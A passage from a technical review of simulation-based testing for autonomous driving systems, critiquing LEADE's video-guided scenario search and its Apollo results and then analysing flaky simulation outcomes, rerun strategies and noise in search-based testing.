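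The fitness of a scenario is the edit distance between this sequence and the human's, which is the lowest total penalty for turning one into the other by deleting, inserting and replacing actions. Deletions and insertions have a fixed penalty, while the penalty for a replacement depends on how different the two actions are.

Suppose the human follows the lane, decelerates, accelerates and turns left, while the ego vehicle follows the lane, brakes and turns left. The penalty is 0.5 for replacing "brake" with "decelerate" and 1 for any deletion, insertion or other replacement. The table gives the lowest total penalty for matching the first actions of the ego vehicle (rows) with the first actions of the human (columns).

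| | Start | Follow lane | Decelerate | Accelerate | Turn left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Follow lane | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Brake | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Turn left | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the two actions match, a cell takes the value diagonally above it to the left. Otherwise it takes the smallest of three values: the value above plus the penalty for a deletion, the value to the left plus the penalty for an insertion, or the diagonal value plus the penalty for a replacement. The bottom right cell gives the distance, which is 1.5, the total for replacing "brake" with "decelerate" and inserting "accelerate". The paper's general formula instead adds up all the cells, which would give 18 here and would rarely give zero even for identical sequences. The paper's example counts only the necessary edits, so the formula is probably a mistake.

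This fitness function can detect a missing manoeuvre, but it does not measure timing. In the pedestrian example, a driver who brakes just in time and a driving system that brakes slightly too late both follow the lane and brake, so the function gives a distance of zero. The imagined tracking fault gives a distance of 1 because the braking is missing. A search guided by the remaining gap can detect late braking, but it does not identify missing manoeuvres.

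The ego vehicle can also be right to drive differently from the human. In the left-turn example, an ego vehicle that waits for the oncoming car at 35 metres brakes and accelerates before it turns. The human in the video did neither, so this sensible drive scores 2, while a reckless drive that copies the human scores 0. LEADE doesn't report the sensible drive as a failure, because the oracle must also find a violation, but the search may run more simulations of scenarios like it.

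### The inner layer: a distance and a threshold

The outer layer passes every scenario with a violation to the inner layer, which tries other trajectories for the surrounding road users, again without changing the behaviour. Tian and colleagues want to find out whether the violation is "universal" in the traffic situation that the abstract scenario describes.

The test relies on distances between trajectories. For two trajectories with waypoints (*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ) and (*x*′ₖ, *y*′ₖ), the distance is

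*TD* = Σₖ √((*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ)² + (*y*ₖ − *y*′ₖ)²).

The distance between two scenarios, *ED*, is the average *TD* over all pairs of road users with one from each scenario. LEADE uses the distances between the violation and a set of other scenarios to calculate a value, *RV*, and records the violation if *RV* is at least *M*, which Tian and colleagues set to 10.

Since *TD* is a sum, it grows with the number of waypoints. Moving one car 1 metre to the side gives a distance of 10 if its trajectory has ten waypoints, which just reaches the threshold. With fifty waypoints, moving the car 20 centimetres would be enough.

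Averaging over all pairs can also make an unchanged scenario exceed the threshold. Suppose two cars drive side by side, 3.5 metres apart, with ten waypoints each. If we compare this scenario with an exact copy of itself, the distance is 0 between each car and its own copy, but 35 between each car and the copy of the other. The average of the four values is 17.5, which is above the threshold.

The definition of *RV* is also unclear. As printed, it returns the scenario with the largest sum of distances, not a number that LEADE could compare with *M*. If *RV* is meant to be the sum, it grows with the number of scenarios in the set. For example, twenty variations at a distance of 0.5 each would give 10. If it is meant to be the largest distance, the result depends on a single scenario.

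Tian and colleagues justify the threshold by citing AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, and explain that a distance above 20 can separate different categories of scenarios, but they do not explain why they chose 10. More importantly, a rule for separating categories helps remove duplicates by determining whether two scenarios are different enough to count separately, but it doesn't measure how often a violation recurs.

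The inner layer's result determines whether LEADE records a violation, while the outer layer scores scenarios by how much they differ from the human's actions. The inner layer therefore filters the outer search's results but does not guide the search. LEADE is more loosely nested than a search that scores each scenario by its inner search's result.

### The experiment with Apollo

Tian and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0, with all its modules switched on, in SORA-SVL on a map of San Francisco. They picked 100 videos at random and generated 10 scenarios from each, or 1,000 per search, and repeated the experiment five times. They excluded violations that resulted from illegal behaviour by other road users.

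One baseline, LEADE_r, draws the other road users' parameters at random but keeps their behaviour the same as in the video. The other, M-CPS, reproduces each video and mutates the scenario to find collisions.

LEADE found violations in an average of 74 videos, LEADE_r in 54 and M-CPS in 25. The average number of violating scenarios was 143 or 167 for LEADE (the paper gives both), 79 for LEADE_r and 38 for M-CPS. LEADE covered ten types of violation, LEADE_r five or six (the paper gives both) and M-CPS three.

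M-CPS was at a disadvantage because it is designed for accident videos and described the road users less accurately. It also searches only for collisions, whereas LEADE counts blocked traffic and broken traffic rules too. LEADE_r is the more informative baseline because it explores the same range of scenarios as LEADE.

### Ten ways to fail

To find out what caused a violation, LEADE replays the scenario several times, removing a different road user each time. If the violation still happens, that road user was not essential. This gives a developer a simpler scenario to examine, but it can miss overlapping causes. If either of two cars would have been enough to cause the violation, it still happens when only one is removed, so LEADE classifies both as inessential.

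The researchers grouped the violations by their essential road users and diagnosed an error for each group:

| Type | Situation | Diagnosed error in Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right turn at an intersection | Assumes that two cars in a row have the same speed |
| 2 | Lane change | Ignores a car that accelerates from behind in the next lane |
| 3 | Crossing an intersection | Mistakes two cars side by side for one |
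| 4 | Left turn at an intersection | Reacts late to another car's right of way |
| 5 | Straight road, vehicles ahead slow down or stop | Cannot change lane again |
| 6 | Right turn at a T-junction | Cannot switch to another lane during the turn |
| 7 | Left turn or crossing at an intersection | Misjudges two cars that pass one after the other |
| 8 | Crossing behind a vehicle, with a pedestrian nearby | Does not anticipate danger when someone ahead brakes hard |
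| 9 | Straight road, two slow vehicles ahead | Mistakes them for static objects |
| 10 | Right turn or crossing near a truck | Does not allow for the truck's size |

In one example of type 7, two oncoming cars cross the intersection while the ego vehicle is about to turn left. The human driver in the video slowed down, let the second car pass and then completed the turn. Apollo stopped for the first car but misjudged the distance and speed of the second, started to turn and hit it.

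Type 1 is a similar mistake during a right turn. Suppose the turn takes 4 seconds and the second of two cars from the left is 40 metres away, travelling at 8 metres per second. At a constant speed it would arrive after 5 seconds, which leaves enough time for the turn. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it arrives after 3.5 seconds and the ego vehicle is still in its way. A driving system that assumes the second car will keep the speed of the first will not predict the earlier arrival.

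Seven of the ten types involve two other road users, so a search with only one other car would probably have missed most of them. The diagnoses are less certain than those of Kim and colleagues, who confirmed four of theirs by patching Apollo and rerunning it.

### Is the violation universal?

A violation is universal in a traffic situation if it occurs in all, or nearly all, concrete scenarios that fit its description. Universality therefore depends on the share of variations that fail. LEADE's threshold instead measures how far apart scenarios are, even if *RV* is read most favourably, as the largest distance to a variation that also ends in a violation.

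The pedestrian example shows the difference. Collisions occur below 21 metres and, because of the tracking fault, between 31 and 34 metres. The pedestrian stands still, so one waypoint describes their position. Suppose the inner layer can move them by up to 13 metres in either direction.

| Original collision | Range of variations | Share that end in a collision | Largest distance to another collision |
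|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 14 m | 1 to 27 m | 77% | 13 m |
| Pedestrian at 33 m | 20 to 46 m | 15% | 13 m |

Both collisions pass the threshold of 10 with the same value, although one persists in most variations and the other in few. For the collision at 33 metres, the distant variation at 20 metres has a different cause, because there the car detects the pedestrian but brakes too late.

The experiment's results for LEADE_r provide better evidence on universality. This baseline draws scenarios at random from those that fit each video, so the share with a violation estimates how common violations are in these situations. On average, 79 of 1,000 scenarios had one, or about 8 percent.

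LEADE_r's violations were also spread over 54 of the 100 videos. If Apollo failed in every version of certain situations and in no version of the others, the 79 violations would come from about eight videos, with ten violations each. If every scenario had the same 7.9 percent chance of a violation regardless of the video, we would expect at least one violation in 100 × (1 − 0.921¹⁰), or about 56, of the videos. Apollo's failures in this experiment therefore look rare and scattered across situations, and very few can have been universal in the sense Tian and colleagues intended. Some may still persist within a smaller range of variations than the abstract scenario allows.

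The comparison with LEADE_r cannot isolate the inner layer's contribution, because LEADE_r also lacks the outer layer's guidance. Running the outer search with and without the inner layer would separate the two effects. If the inner layer only filters violations, removing it cannot lower the number found, so LEADE's lead over random sampling must come from the outer layer. If the inner layer's variations also count as results, some of the extra violations may be near-copies.

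The simulation budgets may also differ. All methods produced 1,000 scenarios, but the comparison is fair only if that number includes the inner layer's simulations. In experiments with the newer LEADE, Tian reports that generating and running one scenario takes 23 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 scenarios take 6.4 hours. Trying 20 variations for each of 150 violations would add 3,000 simulations and another 19 hours, enough time for random sampling to try 3,000 more scenarios.

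### What the results do support

The strongest result in LEADE's favour is that it found violations in 74 videos, compared with 54 for random sampling. Each video counts only once, so similar collisions from the same video cannot inflate the figure. Both methods started from the same videos and kept the same behaviour. Unless the inner layer's extra simulations explain the difference, guiding the search by the human's actions helps find violations in situations where random variations reveal none.

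The scenarios are also more relevant to ordinary driving than those of a search that lets other cars swerve into the ego vehicle. The surrounding traffic obeys the law and does what real traffic did in the video, so a collision is more likely to reveal a fault in the driving system. Tian defends the same restriction in the newer method, accepting that it may miss violations caused by abnormal behaviour but arguing that current driving systems still have so many problems in lawful traffic that these should come first. This priority is reasonable for a developer, as long as nobody takes the result as evidence that the car can cope with abnormal behaviour, such as a pedestrian ignoring a red light.

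The inner layer's test is also useful, and LEADE could improve it with little extra work. It already varies the trajectories and simulates the results, so it could draw the variations at random and report how many it tried and how many failed. If 20 out of 20 random variations fail, a tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 86 percent of all variations do. If only 3 out of 20 fail, the violation is still real, but the developer knows that it depends on the details of the trajectories.

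## Why the same test can give different results

A scenario can pass on one run and fail on the next even when nobody has changed it. If a tester runs 20 variations of a violation once each and 3 fail, they can't tell whether the violation depends on the exact movements of the other road users or whether the same variation would give different results if run again.

### Sources of variance

Programs take their "random" numbers from a sequence that depends on a starting number, called the random seed. (The seeds of a fuzzer are unrelated; they are scenarios.) A program makes the same random choices each time it runs with the same random seed. The table shows how much reusing the seed helps.

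| Source of variance | Example | Does a fixed random seed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search | Initial scenarios, mutations | Yes, if every simulation returns the same score as before |
| Deliberate randomness in the simulation | Background drivers who choose manoeuvres at random | Yes, if the simulator gives access to the seed |
| Unintended nondeterminism in the simulator | Parallel tasks that finish in a different order | No |
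| The driving system | A model that samples its actions; messages that arrive late | It removes the sampling but not the delays |
| A language model that writes scenarios | Different trajectories from the same prompt | Only if the model supports it |

The first row matters because a genetic algorithm chooses parents by their scores. In the two-generation example, scenario C survived the first generation instead of B because its gap was about half a metre smaller. If the car in B had started to brake one simulation step later, its gap would have been 0.9 metres smaller and B would have survived instead of C. From then on, the search would have generated different scenarios, even with the same seed.

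Deliberate randomness makes a simulation more realistic. Osikowicz and colleagues give as examples a lidar that occasionally loses weak measurement points and background drivers whose choices follow statistics from real traffic. Testers can repeat such a run only if they control the random seed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) report in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that BeamNG.tech offers no way to keep the models of the other vehicles or the traffic lights fixed.

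Unintended nondeterminism comes from the way simulators run on a computer. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews the possible causes. Game engines divide their work among many processor cores to run faster, and the operating system controls when each task runs. If two tasks affect the same car, their order can change the result. Osikowicz and colleagues also suspect rounding errors, but Chance and colleagues point out that the same calculation always produces the same rounding error. Rounding causes variance only if something else, such as parallel execution, changes the order of the calculations.

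Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) found in *Beyond Infraction Scores* that a fixed random seed does not reproduce a run in CARLA, so they treat every run as an independent random draw.

The driving system itself can add variance. In *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Klikovits and Arcaini (2021) tested Autonomoose, a driving system whose modules exchange messages with varying delays. The smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another car differed by up to several metres across runs of the same scenario. Software can also be random by design. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) describe a lift controller that can behave differently on each run, even in a deterministic simulator, because it uses a genetic algorithm to assign lifts to passengers.

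When results differ between runs, it can be hard to tell whether the simulator or the driving system is the cause. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran one hard-braking scenario three times with each of two drivers. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver, had the same speed profile every time. Think2Drive, which was trained by reinforcement learning, varied in speed, with an average standard deviation of 3.02 metres per second. Think2Drive may choose its actions partly at random, or it may react strongly to tiny differences in the simulation that do not affect PDM-Lite. A fixed random seed would help only if Think2Drive's choices are random.

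Language models add variance before the simulation starts. LEADE asks GPT-4 to write trajectories, so the same video may produce a different scenario each time. Saving the finished scenario lets reruns use the same one, but repeating the whole method may still produce different scenarios. Bulat and colleagues limit the problem by turning a plain-language request into a formal plan, from which a deterministic program builds the scenarios. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a finding by Berndt and colleagues that database tests written by language models are often flakier than the existing tests. This may not apply to driving scenarios, since the main cause of that flakiness was that databases return data in no fixed order.

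### Soft and hard flakiness

Amini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flakiness. If *n* reruns of a scenario have the fitness values *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, its soft flakiness is the spread of these values,

max(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ) − min(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ).

A scenario is hard flaky if its verdict changes between reruns, which happens when at least one fitness value is above the threshold for passing and at least one is not. A hard flaky scenario always has some soft flakiness, but fitness can vary without changing the verdict.

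In the pedestrian example, suppose the driving system sometimes starts to brake one simulation step early or late, so that its reaction time is 0.45, 0.5 or 0.55 seconds. At 14 metres per second, each step changes the final gap by 0.7 metres.

| Pedestrian appears at | Gap, 0.45 s | Gap, 0.5 s | Gap, 0.55 s | Soft flakiness | Hard flaky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 4.7 m | 4.0 m | 3.3 m | 1.4 m | No, the car always stops in time |
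| 21.2 m | 0.9 m | 0.2 m | −0.5 m | 1.4 m | Yes |
| 20 m | −0.3 m | −1.0 m | −1.7 m | 1.4 m | No, the car always hits the pedestrian |

All three scenarios vary by the same amount, but the verdict changes only in the one at 21.2 metres, where a delay of one step turns a safe stop into a collision at about 2.6 metres per second. The verdict can change in this way at any distance between 20.3 and 21.7 metres, so the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios becomes a band 1.4 metres wide.

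Soft flakiness also depends on the fitness function. If the fitness is the minimum distance, the scenario at 20 metres has no soft flakiness, because the distance is zero in every run. The impact speed still varies between those runs, from 2.0 to 4.9 metres per second.

Bulat and colleagues use differences between repeated runs of the same test to locate the boundary between passing and failing. In one test, the ego vehicle has to pass between two parked cars, and they narrow the gap from one scenario to the next. If the ego vehicle gets through in only some of the runs at a given width, they fit a curve to the success rate and place the boundary where it crosses one half. If repeated runs agree at every width, they know only that the boundary lies between two of the widths they tested.

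### Deviations of a few centimetres

Chance and colleagues measured how much road users' paths vary between runs of the same test in CARLA 0.9.6. They built six tests at a T-junction in which cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints, with no driving system, and ran each test 1,000 times. They also ran other programs at the same time to load the computer's processors by up to 95 percent. The table shows the largest standard deviation of any road user's position at any moment, so individual runs could stray further.

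| Test | All results | Before any collision, load of at most 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Collisions caused the largest deviations. In the test where a car hit the pedestrian, even the uninvolved car began to deviate about five seconds later. The paths were also less repeatable when the computer was busy. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced this effect but did not remove it, so task scheduling probably explains only part of the effect.

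Large deviations can be rare. In an initial test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, ten runs would have only a 3 percent chance of including a deviation that large.

A shift of a few centimetres changes the camera image, so the driving system may detect an obstacle one step later. In the pedestrian example, this delay turns a difference of centimetres into one of 0.7 metres. Without such a delay, a few centimetres would seldom determine whether two cars collide.

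### Changing verdicts in five test setups

Amini and colleagues generated random scenarios for five combinations of simulator, driving system and scenario type, and ran each scenario ten times. They used 1,000 scenarios per combination, but only 100 for TransFuser, where each run took 12 minutes. They fixed the random seeds where they could and made the simulators wait for the driving system at every step. The table shows the share of hard-flaky scenarios for each requirement.

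| Simulator and driving system | Stay in lane | Avoid vehicles | Avoid static objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Traffic Manager | 6% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG.tech, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG.tech, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

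Soft flakiness was at least as widespread. Amini and colleagues counted it as noticeable if it exceeded 5 percent of the largest value for the same setup and requirement, which it did in between 4 and 98 percent of the scenarios.

Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios from the Traffic Manager and Pylot setups to check whether simulator glitches explained the differing results. In 28 scenarios, the driving was plausible but the outcome varied. For example, a car hit another vehicle in some runs and avoided it in others. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for instance by suddenly turning on the spot. Only one scenario showed something physically impossible, as the streets disappeared under the car. Testers who discard all flaky runs as glitches could therefore miss faults in the driving system.

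### Flaky benchmark scenarios

Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios ten times, with TransFuser++ driving in CARLA 0.9.15. The result varied between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6 percent), and 46 of those had three or more different results. In MetaDrive, with a simple neural network driving, results varied in only 3 of 1,000 randomly generated scenarios.

Their definition is broader than hard flakiness. They count a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changes between runs, even if every run fails, as when some runs have one collision and others have two. In one of the flakiest scenarios, another car cuts in front of the ego vehicle on a motorway. In one run, the other car accelerates past the ego vehicle before changing lane, and the collision is so severe that the ego vehicle has to stop. In another, the other car changes lane while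 still behind, and the ego vehicle recovers from a milder collision. An oracle that only checks for collisions would fail both runs.

To find the causes, Osikowicz and colleagues compared two runs of each scenario step by step and looked for the first difference in the sensor data or the driving commands. All 220 pairs of CARLA runs differed. In 217 of them, the first difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor data, so the researchers attribute it to the way CARLA sets up a scenario. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 pairs differed. In 58 of these, the first difference appeared in the first or second set of sensor data, and in 9 it was in a driving command.

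The method may attribute differences to the simulator too often. It compares the direction of two lists of numbers but ignores their magnitude, so it treats light and hard braking as identical if the car is not steering or accelerating. The different braking would then affect the next sensor data, and the method would wrongly attribute that change to the simulator.

The oracle can also be flaky. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) describes a scenario in which a bug lets the ego vehicle drive through a street barrier. The vehicle drove through it in every run, but CARLA's collision sensor reported anywhere from zero to five collisions.

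The requirements most affected in the newer study were avoiding other vehicles and keeping up with traffic. For each flaky scenario, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the number of violations over the ten runs. It averaged 0.32 for collisions with vehicles, about what one collision in ten runs would give, and 0.47 for driving too slowly. The average was below 0.1 for every other requirement. Osikowicz and colleagues take this as a sign that CARLA can test those requirements reliably, but a low average can also mean that few scenarios test the requirement. For collisions with pedestrians, the average was 0.01, but one scenario had a standard deviation of 0.63.

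### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the difference arises because Amini and colleagues report each requirement separately, while Osikowicz and colleagues combine all of them. In the Traffic Manager setup, 4 to 16 percent of the scenarios are flaky for a given requirement, but between 16 and 33 percent must be flaky for at least one, depending on how much the four groups overlap. This combined rate is much closer to 43.6 percent.

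The type of scenario can matter even more. The two BeamNG.tech setups used the same simulator and driving system, but the verdict on lane keeping changed in 66.9 percent of the scenarios with traffic and intersections and in only 0.9 percent of those on an empty single-lane road. Similarly, when Valle and colleagues reduced failing tests of elevators and robots to the events needed to cause the failure, the failure often recurred more reliably.

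The driving system also affects how flaky the tests are, although its effect is less clear. Amini and colleagues conclude that Pylot, a modular system, is less flaky than the end-to-end TransFuser because its conventional controller can smooth out small errors in the neural networks' output. The lane-keeping results support this, with a flaky rate of 1.2 percent for Pylot and 40 percent for TransFuser. For avoiding vehicles, however, Pylot's rate was slightly higher than TransFuser's.

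These studies don't give a basis for ranking the simulators by flakiness. Amini and colleagues found more flakiness in BeamNG.tech than in CARLA, but they tested each simulator with its own built-in driver. Osikowicz and colleagues changed both the driving system and the scenarios when they moved from CARLA to MetaDrive. Their two CARLA studies are also hard to compare, because the earlier one, which found 40 of 128 scenarios (31.3 percent) flaky, used an older version of CARLA and different scenarios. Whether a violation found in one simulator also occurs in another is a separate question, though *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* gives flakiness as a possible reason for disagreement between simulators.

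The threshold for passing matters because a small change in fitness can flip the verdict of a scenario close to it. In the BeamNG.tech tests of avoiding vehicles, 744 scenarios were hard flaky but only 462 had noticeable soft flakiness, so at least 282 changed their verdict although their fitness hardly varied. A slightly different threshold could have given a very different rate of hard flakiness.

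The number of reruns does not explain the gap between the two groups, since both used ten, but it means that both probably missed some flaky scenarios. If a scenario fails in a share *q* of all runs, the chance of seeing both verdicts in *n* runs is

1 − *q*ⁿ − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a scenario fails in 10 percent of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 27 percent with three runs, 65 percent with ten and 96 percent with thirty. A scenario that fails in 1 percent of runs would look consistent in a set of ten runs about 90 percent of the time, because all ten would pass.

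### Searching where verdicts change

A search for the boundary of failure should produce more flaky scenarios than random sampling does. In the pedestrian example, with the car at 14 metres per second, the flaky band is 1.4 metres wide. About 2 percent of scenarios fall into the band if a tester picks the distance at random between 0 and 60 metres, compared with 35 percent if a search has narrowed the range to between 19 and 23 metres.

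Selecting tests because they failed once adds to the effect. Suppose a search runs 1,000 near-miss scenarios once each, and each has a 5 percent chance of ending in a collision. The search will record about 50 violations, but each will recur in only about one of twenty reruns.

The argument applies best to searches that favour borderline cases, such as AV-Fuzzer's local search around near misses. It may also apply to the search by Calò and colleagues for avoidable collisions. That search favours collisions that a small change of settings would prevent, and a small random change in the driving system's behaviour may prevent them too. The argument does not apply to a guided search that keeps minimising the gap, because it will pass through the band and end up with pedestrians 5 metres ahead of the car, where a collision is certain whatever the reaction time.

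Klikovits and Arcaini provide the closest evidence. In their scenario, the ego vehicle crosses a junction while another car ignores a stop sign. They varied the other car's starting position within a range where they expected a collision and ran each position 30 times. No position led to a collision every time. They then used NSGA-II to minimise both the distance between the cars and the other car's speed, which favours borderline collisions. When the algorithm ran each scenario only once, it kept some scenarios because of a lucky run that scored better than their average over 30 reruns.

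None of these studies compares the share of flaky scenarios in a guided search with the share in a random sample. Klikovits and Arcaini had no random baseline, and Osikowicz and colleagues used a fixed benchmark. Osikowicz and colleagues cite Amini and colleagues as evidence that flakiness distorts search algorithms, but the algorithm in that experiment was random testing. To measure the difference, a tester would have to draw scenarios from the same space by guided search and at random, then rerun each one the same number of times.

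## Repeating a simulation within the search

A scenario can pass on one run and fail on the next, so a tester can run it several times. In a nested search, this adds another loop inside the inner layer, because every variation of every scenario needs its own reruns. This loop only repeats one concrete scenario and combines the results into a single score or verdict. Different ways of combining them can lead the search to different scenarios.

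### The worst value, the mean and the share of failures

In the pedestrian example, suppose the reaction time now varies from run to run, following a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. At 14 metres per second the car covers 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds, so the final gap has a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. If the pedestrian appears at 22 metres, the mean gap is 1 metre. A collision occurs when the gap falls to zero, about 0.71 standard deviations below the mean, which happens in about 24 percent of runs.

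The table compares this scenario with two others. In the scenario at 33 metres, the imagined tracking fault now occurs in only one run in five. When it does, the car hits the pedestrian without braking. This counts as a gap of −14 metres, because the car would have needed another 14 metres to stop.

| Pedestrian appears at | Mean gap | Typical worst gap in five runs | Share of runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
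| 20 m | −1.0 m | −2.6 m | 76% |
| 22 m | 1.0 m | −0.6 m | 24% |
| 33 m, occasional tracking fault | 6.8 m | −14 m | 20% |

The mean measures how close the car comes on average. It works well when noise shifts every run a little, but it can hide a rare and severe failure. A search that minimises the mean gap would abandon the scenario at 33 metres, even though one run in five ends in a collision at full speed.

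The worst value shows whether a scenario can fail and how badly, so it ranks the same scenario as the most dangerous of the three. The worst value also depends on the number of runs. For the scenario at 22 metres, the worst gap averages −0.6 metres with five runs, −1.2 with ten and −1.9 with thirty. A search can therefore compare worst values fairly only between scenarios it has run equally often.

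The share of failures shows how often a scenario goes wrong, which a developer will want to know about a reported violation, but it gives the search little guidance. Five runs will almost always produce no failures whether the pedestrian is at 25 metres or at 60 metres, although the scenario at 25 metres is much closer to a collision. A reasonable compromise is to guide the search by the mean or the worst value and to report the share of failures.

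Repeating each simulation can reverse the conclusion of a test of persistence. Suppose a violation occurs in 95 percent of runs, whichever variation the inner search tries. If the inner search runs 20 variations once each, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. In the other 64 percent of cases, at least one run passes by chance, which makes the violation look as if it depended on the other cars' exact movements. If the inner search runs each variation five times and uses the majority result, the chance that all 20 count as failures rises to 98 percent, but this takes 100 simulations instead of 20.

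### How many reruns are enough

The scenario at 22 metres passes 76 percent of runs. The probability of at least one collision in five runs is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75 percent, so a tester who runs it five times still has about a one in four chance of seeing only passes.

The standard error of a mean falls with the square root of the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 1.4 metres, the mean of five runs has a standard error of 0.63 metres, and the mean of 20 runs has half that. Five runs can distinguish a mean gap of 1 metre from one of 4 metres, but not from one of 1.5 metres.

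Estimating the share of failures takes more runs. If the true share is 24 percent, the standard error is 19 percentage points after five runs and 8 after thirty. If the noise is bell-shaped, the tester can estimate the share more precisely from the mean and standard deviation of the gap, as in the calculation above. This does not work for the scenario at 33 metres, because its results fall into two separate groups.

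If every run of a scenario passes, the tester can still put an upper limit on *q*, the share of runs that fail. The probability of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent when *q* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. After *n* passes, the tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that *q* is at most about 3/*n*. Thirty passes give a limit of about 10 percent, and 300 passes give 1 percent. The approximation is too high for very small *n*. After five passes it gives 60 percent, while the exact limit is 45 percent, which still rules out very little.

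### How a search collects lucky outliers

A search that runs each scenario once and keeps the most dangerous result tends to keep scenarios that looked dangerous by chance. Suppose it tries 100 scenarios, each with a true mean gap of 3 metres. The smallest of the 100 measured gaps will be around −0.5 metres, so the search will probably report a collision. Over many reruns, that scenario would have an average gap of 3 metres and a collision in only 1.6 percent of runs.

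These outliers also hide the scenarios that the search should find. If one of the 100 scenarios has a mean gap of 1 metre, it will produce the smallest measured gap only about 16 percent of the time. Averaging five runs of every scenario raises this to 74 percent, but takes 500 simulations instead of 100.

In a genetic algorithm, a lucky score can persist because elitism copies the scenario into the next generation together with its score, and the scenario is normally not simulated again. Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimisation*, demonstrated this by adding artificial noise to a mathematical test problem with a known optimum. After 100 generations, NSGA-II reported values well beyond the optimum. On average, these differed from the true values by more than the standard deviation of the noise. The search also seemed to stop improving, presumably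 because new solutions with ordinary luck could not beat the outliers already in the population. The solutions were still fairly good, so the noise mainly distorted their scores.

One remedy is to evaluate the surviving scenarios again in later generations and average the results, an idea Klikovits and Arcaini attribute to Park and Ryu. This concentrates the reruns on scenarios that the search might otherwise keep because of one unrepresentative result.

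### Ten runs instead of one

Amini and colleagues measured how much rerunning scenarios changes the results of random testing. One version ran each scenario once, while the other ran it ten times and kept the worst value. Each version covered 1,000 scenarios, in 20 searches of 50. The table shows how many scenarios failed in each version.

| Setup | Stay in lane | Avoid vehicles | Avoid static objects | Reach destination |
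|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Traffic Manager | 203 → 611 | 0 → 645 | 122 → 888 | 225 → 489 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 0 → 12 | 19 → 66 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| BeamNG.tech, built-in driver | 240 → 669 | 712 → 744 | 325 → 328 | 129 → 227 |

The increase in failures ranges from 3 to 766, excluding the two requirements that Pylot never violated. Amini and colleagues give the increase as 12 to 888, but these are the totals for ten runs.

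The Traffic Manager figures are doubtful. Reruns can reveal additional failures only in hard-flaky scenarios, because every other scenario has the same result each time. Amini and colleagues had found only 66 hard-flaky scenarios among 1,000 for avoiding vehicles in this setup, far too few to explain 645 additional failures. The Pylot figures are consistent with the earlier count, since the 47 additional failures could come from the 64 hard-flaky scenarios. For BeamNG.tech, the totals for ten runs equal the numbers of hard-flaky scenarios, which would mean no scenario failed all ten times. That is hard to reconcile with the results for static objects, where a single run revealed 325 of the 328 failures.

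Even the reliable figures do not show that reruns are a good way to find failures, because the version with ten runs used ten times as many simulations. If a random scenario fails in a share *q* of its runs, the probability that it fails at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This is never more than *nq*, the average number of failures found by running *n* new scenarios with the same *q* once each. With Pylot, 1,000 single runs found 19 scenarios in which the car failed to avoid another vehicle. At that rate, 10,000 single runs of new scenarios would have found about 190, compared with the 66 found by running 1,000 scenarios ten times.

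In random testing, rerunning a scenario is useful for measuring how often it fails, but not for collecting failing scenarios. A guided search may benefit more from reruns, because a more accurate score for one scenario also improves the choice of the next.

### Predicting which scenarios need reruns

Predicting which scenarios need rerunning would reduce the number of simulations. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to do this from a scenario's parameters and the fitness values of its first run. They counted a scenario as flaky if its fitness varied noticeably across runs for at least one requirement, whether or not the verdict changed. They compared the classifiers with a method that ran each scenario twice and labelled it flaky if the two results differed noticeably.

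| Setup | Flaky scenarios found after two runs | Flaky scenarios found by the classifier after one run | Share of the classifier's "flaky" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Traffic Manager | 37% | 93% | 89% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 44% | 76% | 92% |
| BeamNG.tech | 71% | 93% | 100% |

The classifiers clearly found more flaky scenarios than a second run did. But at least 64 percent of the Traffic Manager scenarios and 68 percent of the BeamNG.tech scenarios were flaky, so labelling every scenario flaky would also have been right most of the time in those two setups. The result for Pylot is more impressive, because at most 42 percent of its scenarios were flaky.

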